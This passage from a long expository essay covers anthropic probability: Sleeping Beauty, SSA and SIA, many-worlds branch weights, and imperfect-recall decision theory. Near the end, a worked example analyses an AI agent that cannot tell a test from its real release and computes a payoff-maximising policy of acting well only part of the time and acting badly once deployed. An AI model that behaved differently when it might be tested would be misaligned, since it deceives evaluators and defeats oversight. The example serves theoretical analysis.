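She prefers the independent coupon by a factor of 5.5, as if she thought humanity was doomed. Armstrong explains that her credence in survival stays at 1/2, but a pound raises the average more when fewer people share it. A total utilitarian values both coupons equally, at 50 pence each.

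The imitation is exact in this example. A person who believed the Doomsday argument and cared only about her own pound would value the coupons at 1/11 and 1/2, also a ratio of 5.5. An observer could not tell from her choices whether she expected extinction or merely averaged. Armstrong concludes that nobody has reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. But he assumed those probabilities at the start, and a follower of SSA believes that an outsider's probabilities omit the evidence of her own birth rank.

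A simpler form of the argument begins from the fact that 90 percent of all humans will be among the last 90 percent. If a person is 90 percent confident that she is one of them, she should be equally confident that the total number of humans will be less than ten times the number born so far. (Armstrong's 2021 article has 100 times, but the reasoning gives ten.)

In that article, Armstrong attributes the mistake to a switch between two proportions. He imagines an AI that creates 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with equal probability, in numbered rooms. In every world that contains people, 90 percent of them are among the last 90 percent. But a person in room 100 can rule out the two smaller worlds, and the other two are equally likely. She is among the last 90 percent in the world of 100 people but not in the world of 1,000, so the probability that she is among them is 1/2.

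He compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on every round, with a 90 percent chance of multiplying her money by ten and a 10 percent chance of losing it all. When she loses, about 90 percent of all the coins she ever had are in that last stake. Yet her chance of losing any particular round was never more than 10 percent. The example shows why the simple argument fails for someone who asks about her own round. A follower of SSA will still ask why the person in room 100 should ignore the fact that she was less likely to be in that room if the world has 1,000 people.

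### Preferences that contain the word "me"

Wei Dai objected to the treatment of selfishness. In his own theory, an agent ranks whole histories of the world. "Give me that chocolate bar" does not rank any histories, because it doesn't specify who should get the chocolate. The agent must first replace "me" with a detailed description of a particular body. Dai thought updateless theories could not handle selfish preferences without this conversion. People are not born with such a description in their heads, and he did not know how to produce one.

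The problem is especially serious when an agent is copied. In a case from the same discussions, an egoist is about to become two copies, one of which will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the chooser will give the other copy the 2 units, since each copy will be a continuation of her. After the copying, the chooser takes the 1 unit for itself. An egoist who foresees this has a reason to turn herself into a different kind of agent before she is copied.

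One reply was that an agent can point to itself without a description. A file address stored on a computer refers to different data if someone moves the address to another machine, but it still refers to the same data if they move the whole computer. Pointing of this kind explains how each copy can know whose pleasure it wants. It doesn't help the egoist before the copying, because two people will soon inherit the same pointer.

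Armstrong's two labelled copies are the kind of conversion Dai asked for. He replaces "me" with "Beauty" in one case and with Beauty or whoever exists alone in the other. The price is 2/3 after the first replacement and 1/2 after the second, so it depends mostly on the conversion, and ADT has no rule for choosing one.

Dai also asked what a selfish agent who pays 1/2 should do once she learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands. The experimenter offers her a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Armstrong calculated that, before hearing her room number, she would want to commit to paying up to 2/3. On tails she has an even chance of being in the other room, so she counts only half of the loss, and a commitment to pay x is worth ((1 − x) − x/2)/2. After hearing the number, she counts the whole loss and pays only up to 1/2. Learning her room number changes both what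 she knows and whose money she cares about. Unless she keeps her commitments, others may be able to exploit her.

A similar case involves a hundred people picked off the street. An experimenter tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells one the opposite. A person who hears "heads" should surely pay nearly 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. But if she averages only over those who heard what she heard, she gives equal weight to a gain of 1 − x if the coin landed heads and a loss of x if it landed tails, where x is the ticket's price in dollars, so she pays no more than 50 cents. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, an agent who averaged this way would hardly ever learn anything. Armstrong answered that she should average over all one hundred people. Then 99 gain on heads and one loses on tails, so she will pay up to 99 cents. This works,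 but it requires her to care about people she already knows she is not.

### What is left of belief

A commenter on the early version complained that Sleeping Beauty had always been a puzzle about what she should believe, not a decision problem. Armstrong replied that asking which odds are the real ones is an error, since agents with different odds can reach the same decisions. He held that an agent who uses SIA and divides responsibility for a joint result among her copies always acts like one who uses SSA and takes full responsibility.

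Another contributor tested this claim with two coins. If both land heads, the incubator creates three Beauties in three rooms. Each of the other three results puts a single Beauty in a different room. A sign in each room truthfully rules out one of the other rooms. The Beauties choose between two donations to charity, and a donation goes through only if they all choose it:

| | Both coins heads | Any other result | Value in advance |
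|---|---|---|---|
| **Donation A** | $12 | $0 | $3.00 |
| **Donation B** | $6 | $2.40 | $3.30 |

Under SIA, an agent gives two heads a probability of 1/2. She divides the results of that world by three, values A at $2.00 and B at $2.20, and correctly chooses B. A halfer who only rules out the world her sign excludes is left with three equally likely worlds. She values A at $4.00 and B at $3.60, and chooses A. Armstrong answered that SSA gives two heads a probability of only 1/4 if all the Beauties created in a world belong to the reference class, in which case the halfer also chooses B. The contributor replied that the result then depends on whether she applies SSA before or after reading the sign. Armstrong agreed, and called this the old reference-class problem. The two kinds of agent therefore make the same choice only with the right reference class, which weakens the case for dismissing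 the question of belief.

Armstrong had other reasons to distrust that question. Suppose an experimenter makes ten identical copies of a person and shows nine of them one thing and the tenth another. The person might put her chance of seeing the second thing at 10 percent, or at 50 percent if she thinks identical copies are not distinct people. It is also unclear whether two identical copies who are about to merge each have a 50 percent chance of dying. Critics answered that being confused about what to expect doesn't make the question meaningless. The doubts also count against Armstrong's own theory, because an altruist who adds up the copies' gains doesn't know how many gains to add if there is no fact about how many copies exist.

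In his later work Armstrong accepted self-locating probabilities again, provided people specify which question they are asking. If a driver in a dark tunnel hears that 99 cars are in the right lane and one is in the left, his probability of being in the left lane is 1 percent by any method. Suppose instead that an AI creates one person in the tunnel on heads and 99 on tails. Armstrong says SIA corresponds to the proportion of all potential people in the tunnel who are in a heads world, which is 1 percent. He says SSA corresponds to a ratio of proportions averaged across the worlds, which is 50 percent if nobody exists outside the tunnel and about 2 percent if 100 other people do. Which action is best is a separate question, which ADT answers without either figure. In an earlier post, *Anthropic probabilities*, he concluded that the debate persists because none of these questions is simple,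 stable and close to what people intuitively mean. The title of his next post in 2021 described SIA as "basically just Bayesian updating on existence", which is how thirders tend to see it.

Some scientific questions still seem to need one answer. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues asked why humanity evolved so early, when small stars will keep planets habitable for trillions of years. They suggested that expanding alien civilisations will eventually fill the universe and prevent later species from evolving. Given when humans evolved, a follower of SSA favours theories that place such aliens moderately close over theories that place them very far away, while a follower of SIA is indifferent. Hanson thought that people should prefer theories that make their own position less surprising. Armstrong matched SIA with the question of what proportions of the universes with humans exactly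 like us have such aliens moderately close or very far away. He added that what would happen to those humans once they expanded into the universe might be a more relevant question for our future. An astronomer who separates these questions still does not know how confident to be that the aliens are close in the actual universe, and followers of SSA and SIA still disagree about that.

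## Quantum branches compared with copies, 2004 to 2026

Under both SSA and SIA, every observer with the same evidence counts once. By that standard, an observer's successors on quantum branches of weight 1/3 and 2/3 count equally. But the Born rule, the formula that equates probabilities with branch weights, makes the outcome on the second branch twice as likely as the outcome on the first. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) note that experiments have confirmed the rule's predictions, in some cases to 13 decimal places. Defenders of many worlds therefore need a reason to treat branches differently from copies. Some say that weight measures how much an agent should care about each successor, and others say that it measures how confident she should be of being on each branch.

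### Weight as a measure of concern

An observer who knows before a measurement that every outcome will occur has nothing obvious to be uncertain about. In 2004, Hilary Greaves argued that a probability need not express uncertainty. On this view, which treats probability as a caring measure, a probability of 1/2 for "up" indicates how much the observer cares about the successor who sees "up", relative to the one who sees "down" (Peter Lewis, *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, 2006).

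An agent who follows it treats a quantum bet as distributing goods among her successors. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, imagine that Alice can pay $20 for a bet that returns $50 if a measurement gives "down". The two outcomes have equal weight. One successor gains $30 and the other loses $20, so the bet is worth (1/2 × 30) − (1/2 × 20) = $5 to her, just as it would be in a single world with an equal chance of each outcome.

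This does not explain why she should care in proportion to weight. David Deutsch in 1999, and later David Wallace, tried to derive the weighting from principles of rational choice. Wallace's version in *The Emergent Multiverse* assumes that an agent can set up measurements with any weights, attach rewards to the outcomes, and erase the record of which outcome led to a reward. Her preferences must also meet these conditions:

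- She can rank the acts open to her consistently.
- If all her successors would prefer one way of continuing to another, she prefers it now (diachronic consistency).
- She does not care about physical details that make no difference to the rewards.
- She does not care about branching itself, if every new branch has the same reward as the old one (branching indifference).
- Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states they produce.
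- Very small changes to an act do not reverse a definite preference.

Suppose she can choose a reward on "up" or the same reward on "down", where the two outcomes have equal weight, and she erases the record of the outcome either way. Both choices leave the same physical state, with a reward on half of the weight and nothing on the other half, so she must be indifferent between them. She therefore cares equally about branches of equal weight. If the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, a further measurement can split the heavier branch into two branches of weight 1/3, each with the same reward as before. By branching indifference, the split changes nothing she values. Two of the three equal-weight branches came from the heavier branch, so that branch gets two-thirds of her concern. The condition about small changes extends the result to irrational weights.

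Critics often reject branching indifference, and the comparison with copies shows why. If someone made another copy of the incubator's agent, an altruist would think the extra copy mattered. Alice might likewise care about the average wealth of her successors, counted by number. With two successors, her bet is worth $5 on average. If a second measurement splits the "up" branch without changing what anyone wins or loses, two successors lose $20 and one gains $30, for an average loss of $3.33.

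Wallace responds that branches have no definite number. They form through decoherence, in which parts of the quantum state stop interfering with one another, and decoherence gives no exact rule for when one branch has become two. So nobody could consistently follow a policy of averaging by number. This argument works against Alice's average, but not against every concern that weight leaves out. The philosopher Huw Price pointed out that an agent might want no copy of herself anywhere to live a truly miserable life, and she can want this without counting branches.

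Sebens and Carroll reject diachronic consistency instead. Suppose Dr Evil knows that his opponents will duplicate him at noon. Before noon he would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if he is in his fortress, but afterwards he would pay only 50 cents, although nothing unexpected has happened. Sebens and Carroll consider this rational, so they think Wallace's version of the condition can't be right.

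Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. Defenders of his derivation can't give the usual answer, that following such rules makes success more likely, until they have derived a notion of probability. Some branches will contain people who break every rule and prosper, and before that point the defenders can't dismiss these people as improbable. One could reply that people accept some standards of consistency without first proving that following them leads to success. That reply seems adequate for consistent ranking. It is less convincing for branching indifference, which has no use outside a branching world and which even careful people might reject.

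### Weight as a credence

Lev Vaidman's sleeping experimenter becomes uncertain about which room he is in only after the measurement. Sebens and Carroll argue that ordinary observers also go through a period of uncertainty after a measurement. A detector at room temperature decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a human thought takes tens of milliseconds. For a short time after any measurement, the observer therefore has copies on different branches who have not yet registered the outcome, and each could ask which branch she is on.

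An agent who applied Elga's principle of indifference to branches, as Dr Evil applies it to copies, would give every branch equal credence. Sebens and Carroll object with an example in which Alice's device measures one particle and, if the result is "up", a second device measures another. Alice sees neither result. After the first measurement there are two branches, and her credence in "down" is 1/2. After the second there are three, one "down" branch with a weight of 1/2 and two "up" branches with weights of 1/4 each. Counting branches equally lowers her credence in "down" to 1/3, although nothing has happened to her, the first particle or her device.

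Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll replace the counting rule with a principle they call epistemic separability. It says that an observer's credence about which of several identical observers she is should depend only on the parts of the universe where she might be. This principle is enough to derive the Born rule.

When two outcomes have equal weight, a second display can show a heart for "up" and a diamond for "down", or the reverse. Switching between these arrangements does not alter the combined state of Alice and the first display, so her credence in "down" must be the same in both. It also does not alter the combined state of Alice and the second display, so her credence in a heart must be the same too. But a heart accompanies "up" in the first arrangement and "down" in the second, so her credences in "up" and "down" must be equal, at 1/2 each. When the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, additional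 displays can divide the heavier branch into two of weight 1/3. Similar comparisons show that all three branches deserve equal credence, which gives the heavier outcome 2/3.

For ordinary duplicates, Sebens and Carroll add that it should not matter where or when each possible location exists. If someone exchanged Dr Evil's fortress for its exact replica, the world would be just as before, so he must be as confident of being in one as in the other. Exchanging two branches of unequal weight would produce a different quantum state, and this argument for equal credence fails. Both results follow from one formula. If w is the weight of the branch on which an observer exists, her credence in being observer i is

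wᵢ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + ...),

where the sum covers every observer with her evidence. Dr Evil and his duplicate are on the same branch, so they have the same weight and each gets 1/2. Successors on branches of weight 1/3 and 2/3 get 1/3 and 2/3.

Vaidman draws the same distinction in *All is Psi* (2016). He writes that duplicates on different planets all have a "measure of existence" of 1, whereas quantum worlds can have different measures.

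Sebens and Carroll's derivation has weak points. If a change in the environment created new copies of an observer elsewhere, separability would leave her no credence to give them, so Sebens and Carroll exclude such changes. Yet the second measurement in their example also creates a new copy of Alice. They admit that this might matter and call their derivation provisional. They also assume that the whole world branches at once, so that events in the Andromeda galaxy continually divide people on Earth. Wallace prefers a view on which a person branches only when the outcome affects her, so until then there aren't two Alices to wonder where they are. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, thought that the difficulties probably doomed this approach to probability.

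A credence that Alice has only after the measurement also doesn't settle what she should do before it. Sebens and Carroll suggest that she should accept the $20 bet because all her successors, before they look at the result, will wish she had. This argument requires a rule that her present choices should match her successors' preferences. That rule is close to the condition they rejected in Wallace's derivation, and they concede that someone would still have to state and defend an acceptable version.

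### Quantum Sleeping Beauty

Peter Lewis's 2007 paper in *Analysis* turned the comparison into a dilemma. He began with a simpler experiment, without a coin, in which researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, with amnesia in between. He compared her with a blindfolded observer of a quantum measurement that has two outcomes of equal weight. Beauty and the observer each have two later selves, who share the original's memories but not each other's. Each later self should assign probability 1/2 to each of the two days, or branches, she might be in.

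On Sunday, Beauty is certain that she will wake on both Monday and Tuesday, whereas the quantum observer is supposed to give each outcome a probability of 1/2 before the measurement. Peter Lewis saw no good reason for the difference. If the observer adopted Beauty's certainty, the many-worlds interpretation would contradict the Born rule. If Beauty instead gave each awakening 1/2, she would have to treat them as though a second fair coin selected one of them. Combining that coin with the original one gives the halfer's figures. Lewis concluded that anyone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation must be a halfer.

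He argued that the caring measure does not avoid the problem, because anything that replaces probability must support the same bets, so Beauty would have to accept an even-odds bet on heads. But this assumes that on tails she divides her concern between Monday and Tuesday, as an averager does. If she gave each awakening her full concern, she would refuse the bet. The caring measure divides concern only among branches, so it does not divide it between these two awakenings, which are on the same branch.

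Papineau and Durà-Vilà made a related point about credence in *A thirder and an Everettian* (2009). Reality branches in the spin measurement but not between Monday and Tuesday. A believer in many worlds needs probabilities below 1 only for futures on different branches, so on Sunday Beauty can remain certain of both awakenings, and she can be a thirder for the usual reasons.

In his *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà* (2008), which circulated before their article appeared, Lewis answered that the underlying physics does not branch either. He thought that in both cases the agent is uncertain of her location within one world, and that any deeper difference is irrelevant because the two agents are in the same position as far as they can tell. In *Reply to Lewis*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà responded that rational credences depend on more than how a situation seems from inside. They argued that people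 should match their credences to objective probabilities, which in the many-worlds interpretation arise only where decoherence produces weighted branches. No such branching separates the two awakenings, so each has an objective probability of 1.

They saw that Lewis could use Vaidman's approach to support his argument. If an observer's probabilities before a measurement come from her successors' uncertainty afterwards, Beauty's uncertainty on waking might likewise give her probabilities on Sunday. They took this as a reason to doubt Vaidman's approach. But Vaidman was himself a thirder, and he answered Lewis differently.

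Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, describes how Vaidman, Berry Groisman and Na'ama Hallakoun reached it. They denied that adding a second quantum coin leaves the problem unchanged. Sebens and Carroll's formula gives the same results, which follow from these branch weights:

| | One coin, two awakenings on tails | Second coin selects the day on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads and Monday** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
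| **Tails and Monday** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Tails and Tuesday** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Total** | 3/2 | 1 |
| **Credence in heads** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A second waking on the same branch has the full weight of that branch, while a second measurement divides the weight. Vaidman considered this resolution one of the attractions of the many-worlds interpretation, and in *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014) he called Lewis's answer an error.

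Zhang defends 1/2 and objects that the calculation normalises twice. In Zhang's view, the weights are probabilities of worlds. The coin produces one split into a heads world and a tails world, each with weight 1/2, and since these weights already add up to 1, dividing them by 3/2 distorts them. But the objection depends on the two tails awakenings sharing the weight of their world, which thirders deny when the coin is an ordinary one. Branch weights determine how likely each world is before anyone counts awakenings, but not whether a world with two awakenings should count double.

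Groisman illustrated the old ambiguity between counting tosses and counting awakenings with a box that receives one green ball when a coin lands heads and two red balls when it lands tails. He thought Beauty's question was like asking for the chance of drawing a green ball from the box, which is one third. Zhang thinks it is like asking for the chance of putting a green ball in after a toss, which is one half.

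### Evidence for many worlds

Thirder reasoning creates another problem, because the many-worlds interpretation predicts more observers than its rivals do. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, imagines a character, Wombat, who gives equal credence to many worlds and to a theory with one world and real chances. He measures a particle and sees "up". If many worlds is true, somebody was certain to see "up", but on the other theory the chance was 1/2. If Wombat updates on the fact that somebody saw "up", his credence in many worlds rises to 2/3. Seeing "down" would have raised it by the same amount. After ten measurements, whatever the results, he would be as sure of many worlds as Tegmark's survivor was after ten clicks. Darren Bradley remarked in 2011 that ancient people could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds by thinking of the theory and watching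 the weather.

Bradley's solution was to treat the way Wombat obtained his evidence as part of that evidence. Wombat learns that he himself saw "up", by a process that could as easily have shown him "down". The probability of this is 1/2 on either theory, so it favours neither theory over the other. Bradley then applied the same reasoning to Technicolor Beauty. She is as likely to see red on heads as on tails, so the colour of her paper gives her no reason to abandon the halfer's answer.

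Wilson accepted Bradley's conclusion about Wombat but not the one about Beauty. He also found a gap in Bradley's inference from the fact that the process doesn't guarantee both colours or both outcomes to the claim that it gives each an equal chance. A process without that guarantee could still produce "up" 99 percent of the time. Bradley used Elga's indifference principle to fill the gap, but that principle conflicts with the Born rule when branches have unequal weight. Wilson preferred to appeal to the physical symmetry of two branches with equal weight.

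Wilson's main objection was that a chance event determines how often Beauty wakes, but no chance event determines whether many worlds is true. Elga's argument for 1/3 uses the coin's known chance, but Wombat has no such chance to use. He concluded that a believer in many worlds can be a thirder about Beauty and still deny that every measurement confirms the theory. Bradley, in a reply also called *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (2015), rejected this distinction and argued that thirders can't avoid the easy confirmation.

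Widstam's master's thesis, *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty* (2020), gives Wilson's distinction a physical basis. It argues that Beauty should be a thirder if heads and tails both occur on real branches, but a halfer if only one of them is real and she doesn't know which. She would give heads a probability of 1/3 after a quantum coin toss, but 1/2 if the experimenter used an unknown digit of π. The presumptuous philosopher could not claim near-certainty either, because no quantum event decides which theory of the universe is true. The drawback is that Beauty has to know the physics of the coin. If the researchers repeated the experiment with successive digits of π, about a third of her awakenings would still follow heads, and a thirder will ask why that frequency should count for a quantum coin but not for digits of π.

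### Counting and selecting

Adlam and Barandes argue that believers in many worlds can't simply count branches, because the number of branches is not well defined and the most natural way of counting gives the wrong probabilities. In 2021, Simon Saunders defended a different count, which he compared to Ludwig Boltzmann's method in statistical mechanics. He divides the quantum state into branches of equal weight. A measurement with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 then has twice as many branches for the second outcome as for the first, and this ratio agrees with the Born rule however finely he divides the state. Since only the ratio matters, the total number of branches doesn't have to be well defined. The derivations above use a similar division. But someone who doubts that weight has anything to do with probability can also ask why the branches should have equal weight.

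Adlam and Barandes have a more general objection. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, that proportion becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble in a suitably random way. In the many-worlds interpretation, every branch exists and nothing selects one for the observer. Adlam and Barandes compare the symmetry arguments of Sebens and Carroll to reasoning from the shape of a dartboard when nobody is throwing darts.

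If this objection succeeds, it also threatens ordinary self-locating beliefs. No random process selects whether a man is Dr Evil or his duplicate, and the incubator's agents did not exist before they were in their rooms. Yet Dr Evil surely shouldn't be certain that he is the original. Someone who thinks he should give the two possibilities equal credence has already accepted a probability without a selection, but can still doubt the Born rule, because the symmetry between two exact duplicates doesn't explain what to do when branch weights differ.

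Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, separates the question of what probability can mean if every outcome occurs from the question of why it should equal the branch weight. Ridley answers the first with self-locating probabilities for worlds that extend through time. If an observer belongs to one complete history, she can wonder which one it is even before the measurement, somewhat as David Lewis's two persons share a body before fission. For the second, Ridley rejects the existing derivations of the Born rule and looks for the rule as a pattern in a version of quantum theory that treats past and future alike. This approach requires additions to the theory that other defenders of many worlds do not make.

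### A life worth 60

An example with invented figures shows how the difference between branches and copies can affect a choice. Suppose an agent can either keep a life worth 60 or accept a quantum gamble. The gamble gives her a life worth 100 in branches with half the total weight and kills her instantly, an outcome worth 0, in the rest. For comparison, suppose a machine could instead duplicate her, instantly destroy one copy, and give the other a life worth 100.

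| | Quantum gamble | Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum, counting branches by weight** | (1/2 × 100) + (1/2 × 0) = 50 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| **Average over survivors** | 50 ÷ 1/2 = 100 | 100 ÷ 1 = 100 |

If she sums by weight, she refuses the quantum gamble, because 50 is less than 60. She would accept it only if she survived in branches with more than 60 percent of the weight. She accepts the duplication, because the machine adds a second life before it ends one, whereas the measurement only divides the weight she already had. If she averages over survivors, she accepts both.

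Sebens and Carroll's test, which asks what her successors will wish she had chosen, gives different results depending on whether death is instantaneous. If it is, the only successor is the survivor, who is glad she gambled. If there is any delay, each of the two successors gives herself an even chance of living, values the gamble at 50, and wishes she had refused. For measurements an observer sees at once, Sebens and Carroll argue that the right choice should not change as the delay shrinks to nothing. Applied to this gamble, their reasoning favours refusing. An agent who averages over survivors must hold that removing the last instant of delay raises the gamble's value from 50 to 100.

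## Beliefs that support the best plan, 2018 to 2026

An agent can avoid sure losses by refusing every bet, so avoiding them is a low standard for good decisions. Conitzer's theorem about additive games used a higher standard, the best expected total, and showed that thirders who follow CDT meet it. But the theorem does not cover the charity game or the absent-minded driver, where payoffs depend on how several choices combine. Researchers later asked, for decision problems in general, which beliefs would leave an agent content to carry out the plan that looked best in advance.

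### Two rules for credence

Suppose an agent follows some policy and finds herself in a situation that can arise at several points, all of which look the same to her. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out two rules for what she should then believe. Both go back to Piccione and Rubinstein. Under generalised thirding, her credence in being at a particular point h is

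P(h) = r(h) ÷ N,

where r(h) is the probability that she reaches h under her policy, and N is the expected number of times the situation arises. Beauty can expect 3/2 wakings, so her credence in the heads waking is (1/2) ÷ (3/2) = 1/3.

Generalised double halving assigns credence to complete courses of events instead of points. If a course z includes the situation at least once, then

P(z) = r(z) ÷ R,

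where r(z) is the probability of that course and R is the probability that the situation arises at all. Beauty is certain to wake, so R is 1 and her credence in heads is 1/2. It is still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, because she was certain to wake on Monday too. This is the double halfer's answer.

### Why the best plan survives

The driver's plan passed a test that holds his other self's behaviour fixed. This test combines CDT with generalised thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes it, and their proof compares two kinds of change.

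Let U be the expected value of a policy in advance. It is a polynomial in the probabilities with which the agent takes each action. If she plans to take action a slightly more often, by a small amount ε, the change applies every time the situation arises. But the chance that it alters her behaviour twice is of the order of ε², which is negligible. To a first approximation, the effect on U is therefore the sum of the effects of taking a once, at each point, with everything else unchanged. A follower of CDT calculates those same effects, and generalised thirding weights each point by its probability. So

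rate of change of U with a = N × (expected value of a under CDT).

If an action she uses had a lower rate of change than another available action, she could improve the policy by shifting a little probability from the first to the second. Under the best policy, every action she uses therefore has the highest rate of change, and so the highest expected value under CDT. In the driver's best plan, exiting and continuing both have a rate of 8/3. Dividing this by 5/3, the number of exits he can expect to reach, gives 8/5, the value he found for each action at an exit.

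The matching result for EDT has a shorter proof. Under EDT, an agent who considers a new way of acting in her present situation assumes she would act that way every time the situation arises. Her behaviour before the first occurrence does not change, so R stays the same. Her expected value is then the contribution to U from all courses that include the situation, divided by a constant. Courses that don't include it contribute the same amount whatever she chooses. If she keeps her policy for other situations fixed, her ranking of the options therefore matches their ranking by U, so an ex ante optimal policy always passes the EDT test. Tewolde and colleagues add that any policy that passes this test also passes the one for CDT with thirding.

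These are the two pairs of belief and decision rule that led Beauty to the Sunday price for her coupon. But the EDT in this theorem is narrower than the theory Conitzer attacked. It treats a choice as evidence only about other occasions when the agent has exactly the same information. Beauty therefore can't infer from her choice in a white room what she does in a black one, so Conitzer's Dutch book fails.

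The halfer also needs a particular rule, generalised double halving. When Technicolor Beauty sees red paper, this rule lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Briggs counted this instability against halfers, but Beauty needs the change to keep to the plan. She sees red once if the coin lands tails and half the time if it lands heads, so buying a tails coupon for x whenever she sees red is worth (1/2)(1 − x) − (1/4)x in advance, which is positive when x is below 2/3. If she used SSA instead, her credence would stay at 1/2 and she would pay at most 1/2 under this narrower EDT.

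### Plans that pass without being best

The theorems show that CDT permits the best plan, but not that it rules out worse ones. Suppose Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and presses A or B each time. Two As pay 1, two Bs pay 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. CDT permits her to press A both times, because if she expects to press A at the other waking, pressing B at this one would earn her nothing.

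She can do even worse. If she presses B with probability q at each waking, the policy is worth (1 − q)² + 2q². At q = 1/3, both buttons have an expected value of 2/3 under CDT, so she has no reason to change, although no other policy is worth so little:

| Policy | Value in advance | Passes under CDT | Passes under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 1 | yes | no |
| **B with probability 1/3** | 2/3 | yes | no |
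| **Always B** | 2 | yes | yes |

All three policies pass under CDT because the test checks only whether a small change would help to a first approximation. Under EDT, Beauty compares all the ways of acting in the situation, so she moves to B.

EDT has the same weakness when the situations differ. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, describes a player with the same payoffs who makes two choices. She can tell the two situations apart, but by the second she has forgotten what she chose in the first. If her policy is to choose A both times, changing either choice alone gains her nothing, so both theories let her stay at A. She could be left with 1 even if choosing B twice paid a million. She would switch to B if she treated a change in one choice as evidence of a change in the other, but that kind of inference loses money in Conitzer's Dutch book. An updateless agent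 avoids both problems by comparing complete policies.

### How hard it is to find a plan

An agent who remembers everything can find her best plan in time that grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For a forgetful agent, the task is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Tewolde and colleagues show that it remains hard even with only one recurring situation and at most three steps in any course of events. The task is hard because U can be almost any polynomial and may have many peaks of different heights.

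Finding a policy that passes the CDT test is easier. A policy passes when no small shift of probability raises U to a first approximation, so a computer can look for one by repeatedly moving in the direction that raises U fastest. A fast method exists for finding one to moderate precision, but very high precision may still take a long time. Finding a policy that passes and is also worth at least a given amount is NP-hard again. Policies that pass under EDT appear to be harder to find than those that pass under CDT, even when the agent has few actions.

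With several players, a game may have no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player could do better by changing only their own. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if her choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. Scoring is worth 3 to her and failing −1. If both players choose at random, she averages 0. She could average 1 by always choosing left, but the goalkeeper would then always jump left, so the game has no equilibrium.

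Lambert, Marple and Shoham proved in 2019 that every such game still has a set of strategies that passes the CDT test. In this game, that set has everyone choose at random, because changing only one of the footballer's two choices doesn't make a match more likely. If her two decision points look identical, she can change both choices together under EDT, and no set of strategies passes.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well computers find such policies. They generated 61 problems, the larger ones with millions of possible points. Some were random, and others resembled the game Battleship, played by someone who forgets every shot that missed. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished on only 28 percent of the problems. Ordinary gradient descent, which climbs U in small steps, found a policy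 that passed the CDT test on 72 percent. Regret matching, a method from poker programs, favours actions that would have done better so far, and a version of it succeeded on 90 percent. A carefully tuned variant of gradient descent reached 98 percent, but regret matching more often found the most valuable policy.

On the problems for which Tewolde and colleagues report detailed results, these local methods reached the best plan whenever Gurobi had established which plan was best, but those were the smaller problems. On three of the random problems, Gurobi ran out of time but still found plans worth about 5 or 6 percent more than the best local method typically reached. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which every local method they tried settles on an arbitrarily bad policy.

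A third group of problems involves an agent that cannot tell a test from the real situation. In one example, it gets 10 for acting badly after its release, 1 for acting well, and nothing if it acts badly in a test. The tester runs up to two tests and goes ahead with each with probability 4/5. If the agent acts well with probability g, its policy is worth

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The best policy is to act well about 55 percent of the time, which is worth 2.43. But always acting badly, which is worth only 2, also passes the CDT test. If the agent expects to act badly everywhere else, it assigns probability 4/5 to being in the first test and 1/5 to having already been released. Acting well now gains 10 if the agent is in the first test and no second test follows, and loses 9 if it has already been released. The expected gain is 4/5 × 1/5 × 10 = 1.6 and the expected loss is 1/5 × 9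 = 1.8, so the agent continues to act badly.

### Choosing inside a prediction

The same uncertainty about being in a test may change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The usual view is that an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, because her choice cannot change what is in them.

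Suppose, however, that the predictor works by simulating the agent. She cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with an agent who gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in it. If she is the real person, taking one box costs her a thousand. Compared with taking both, one box is worth

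(1/2 × 1,000,000) − (1/2 × 1,000) = $499,500

more, and a follower of CDT takes it. Any credence above 1 in 1,001 in being the simulation would be enough.

A less reliable predictor makes the agent's beliefs more important. If it is right 75 percent of the time, the policy of taking one box has an expected value in advance of $750,000, and the policy of taking both has one of $251,000. Cooper and colleagues imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and follows the result. The agent decides once on heads and twice on tails, just as Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4.

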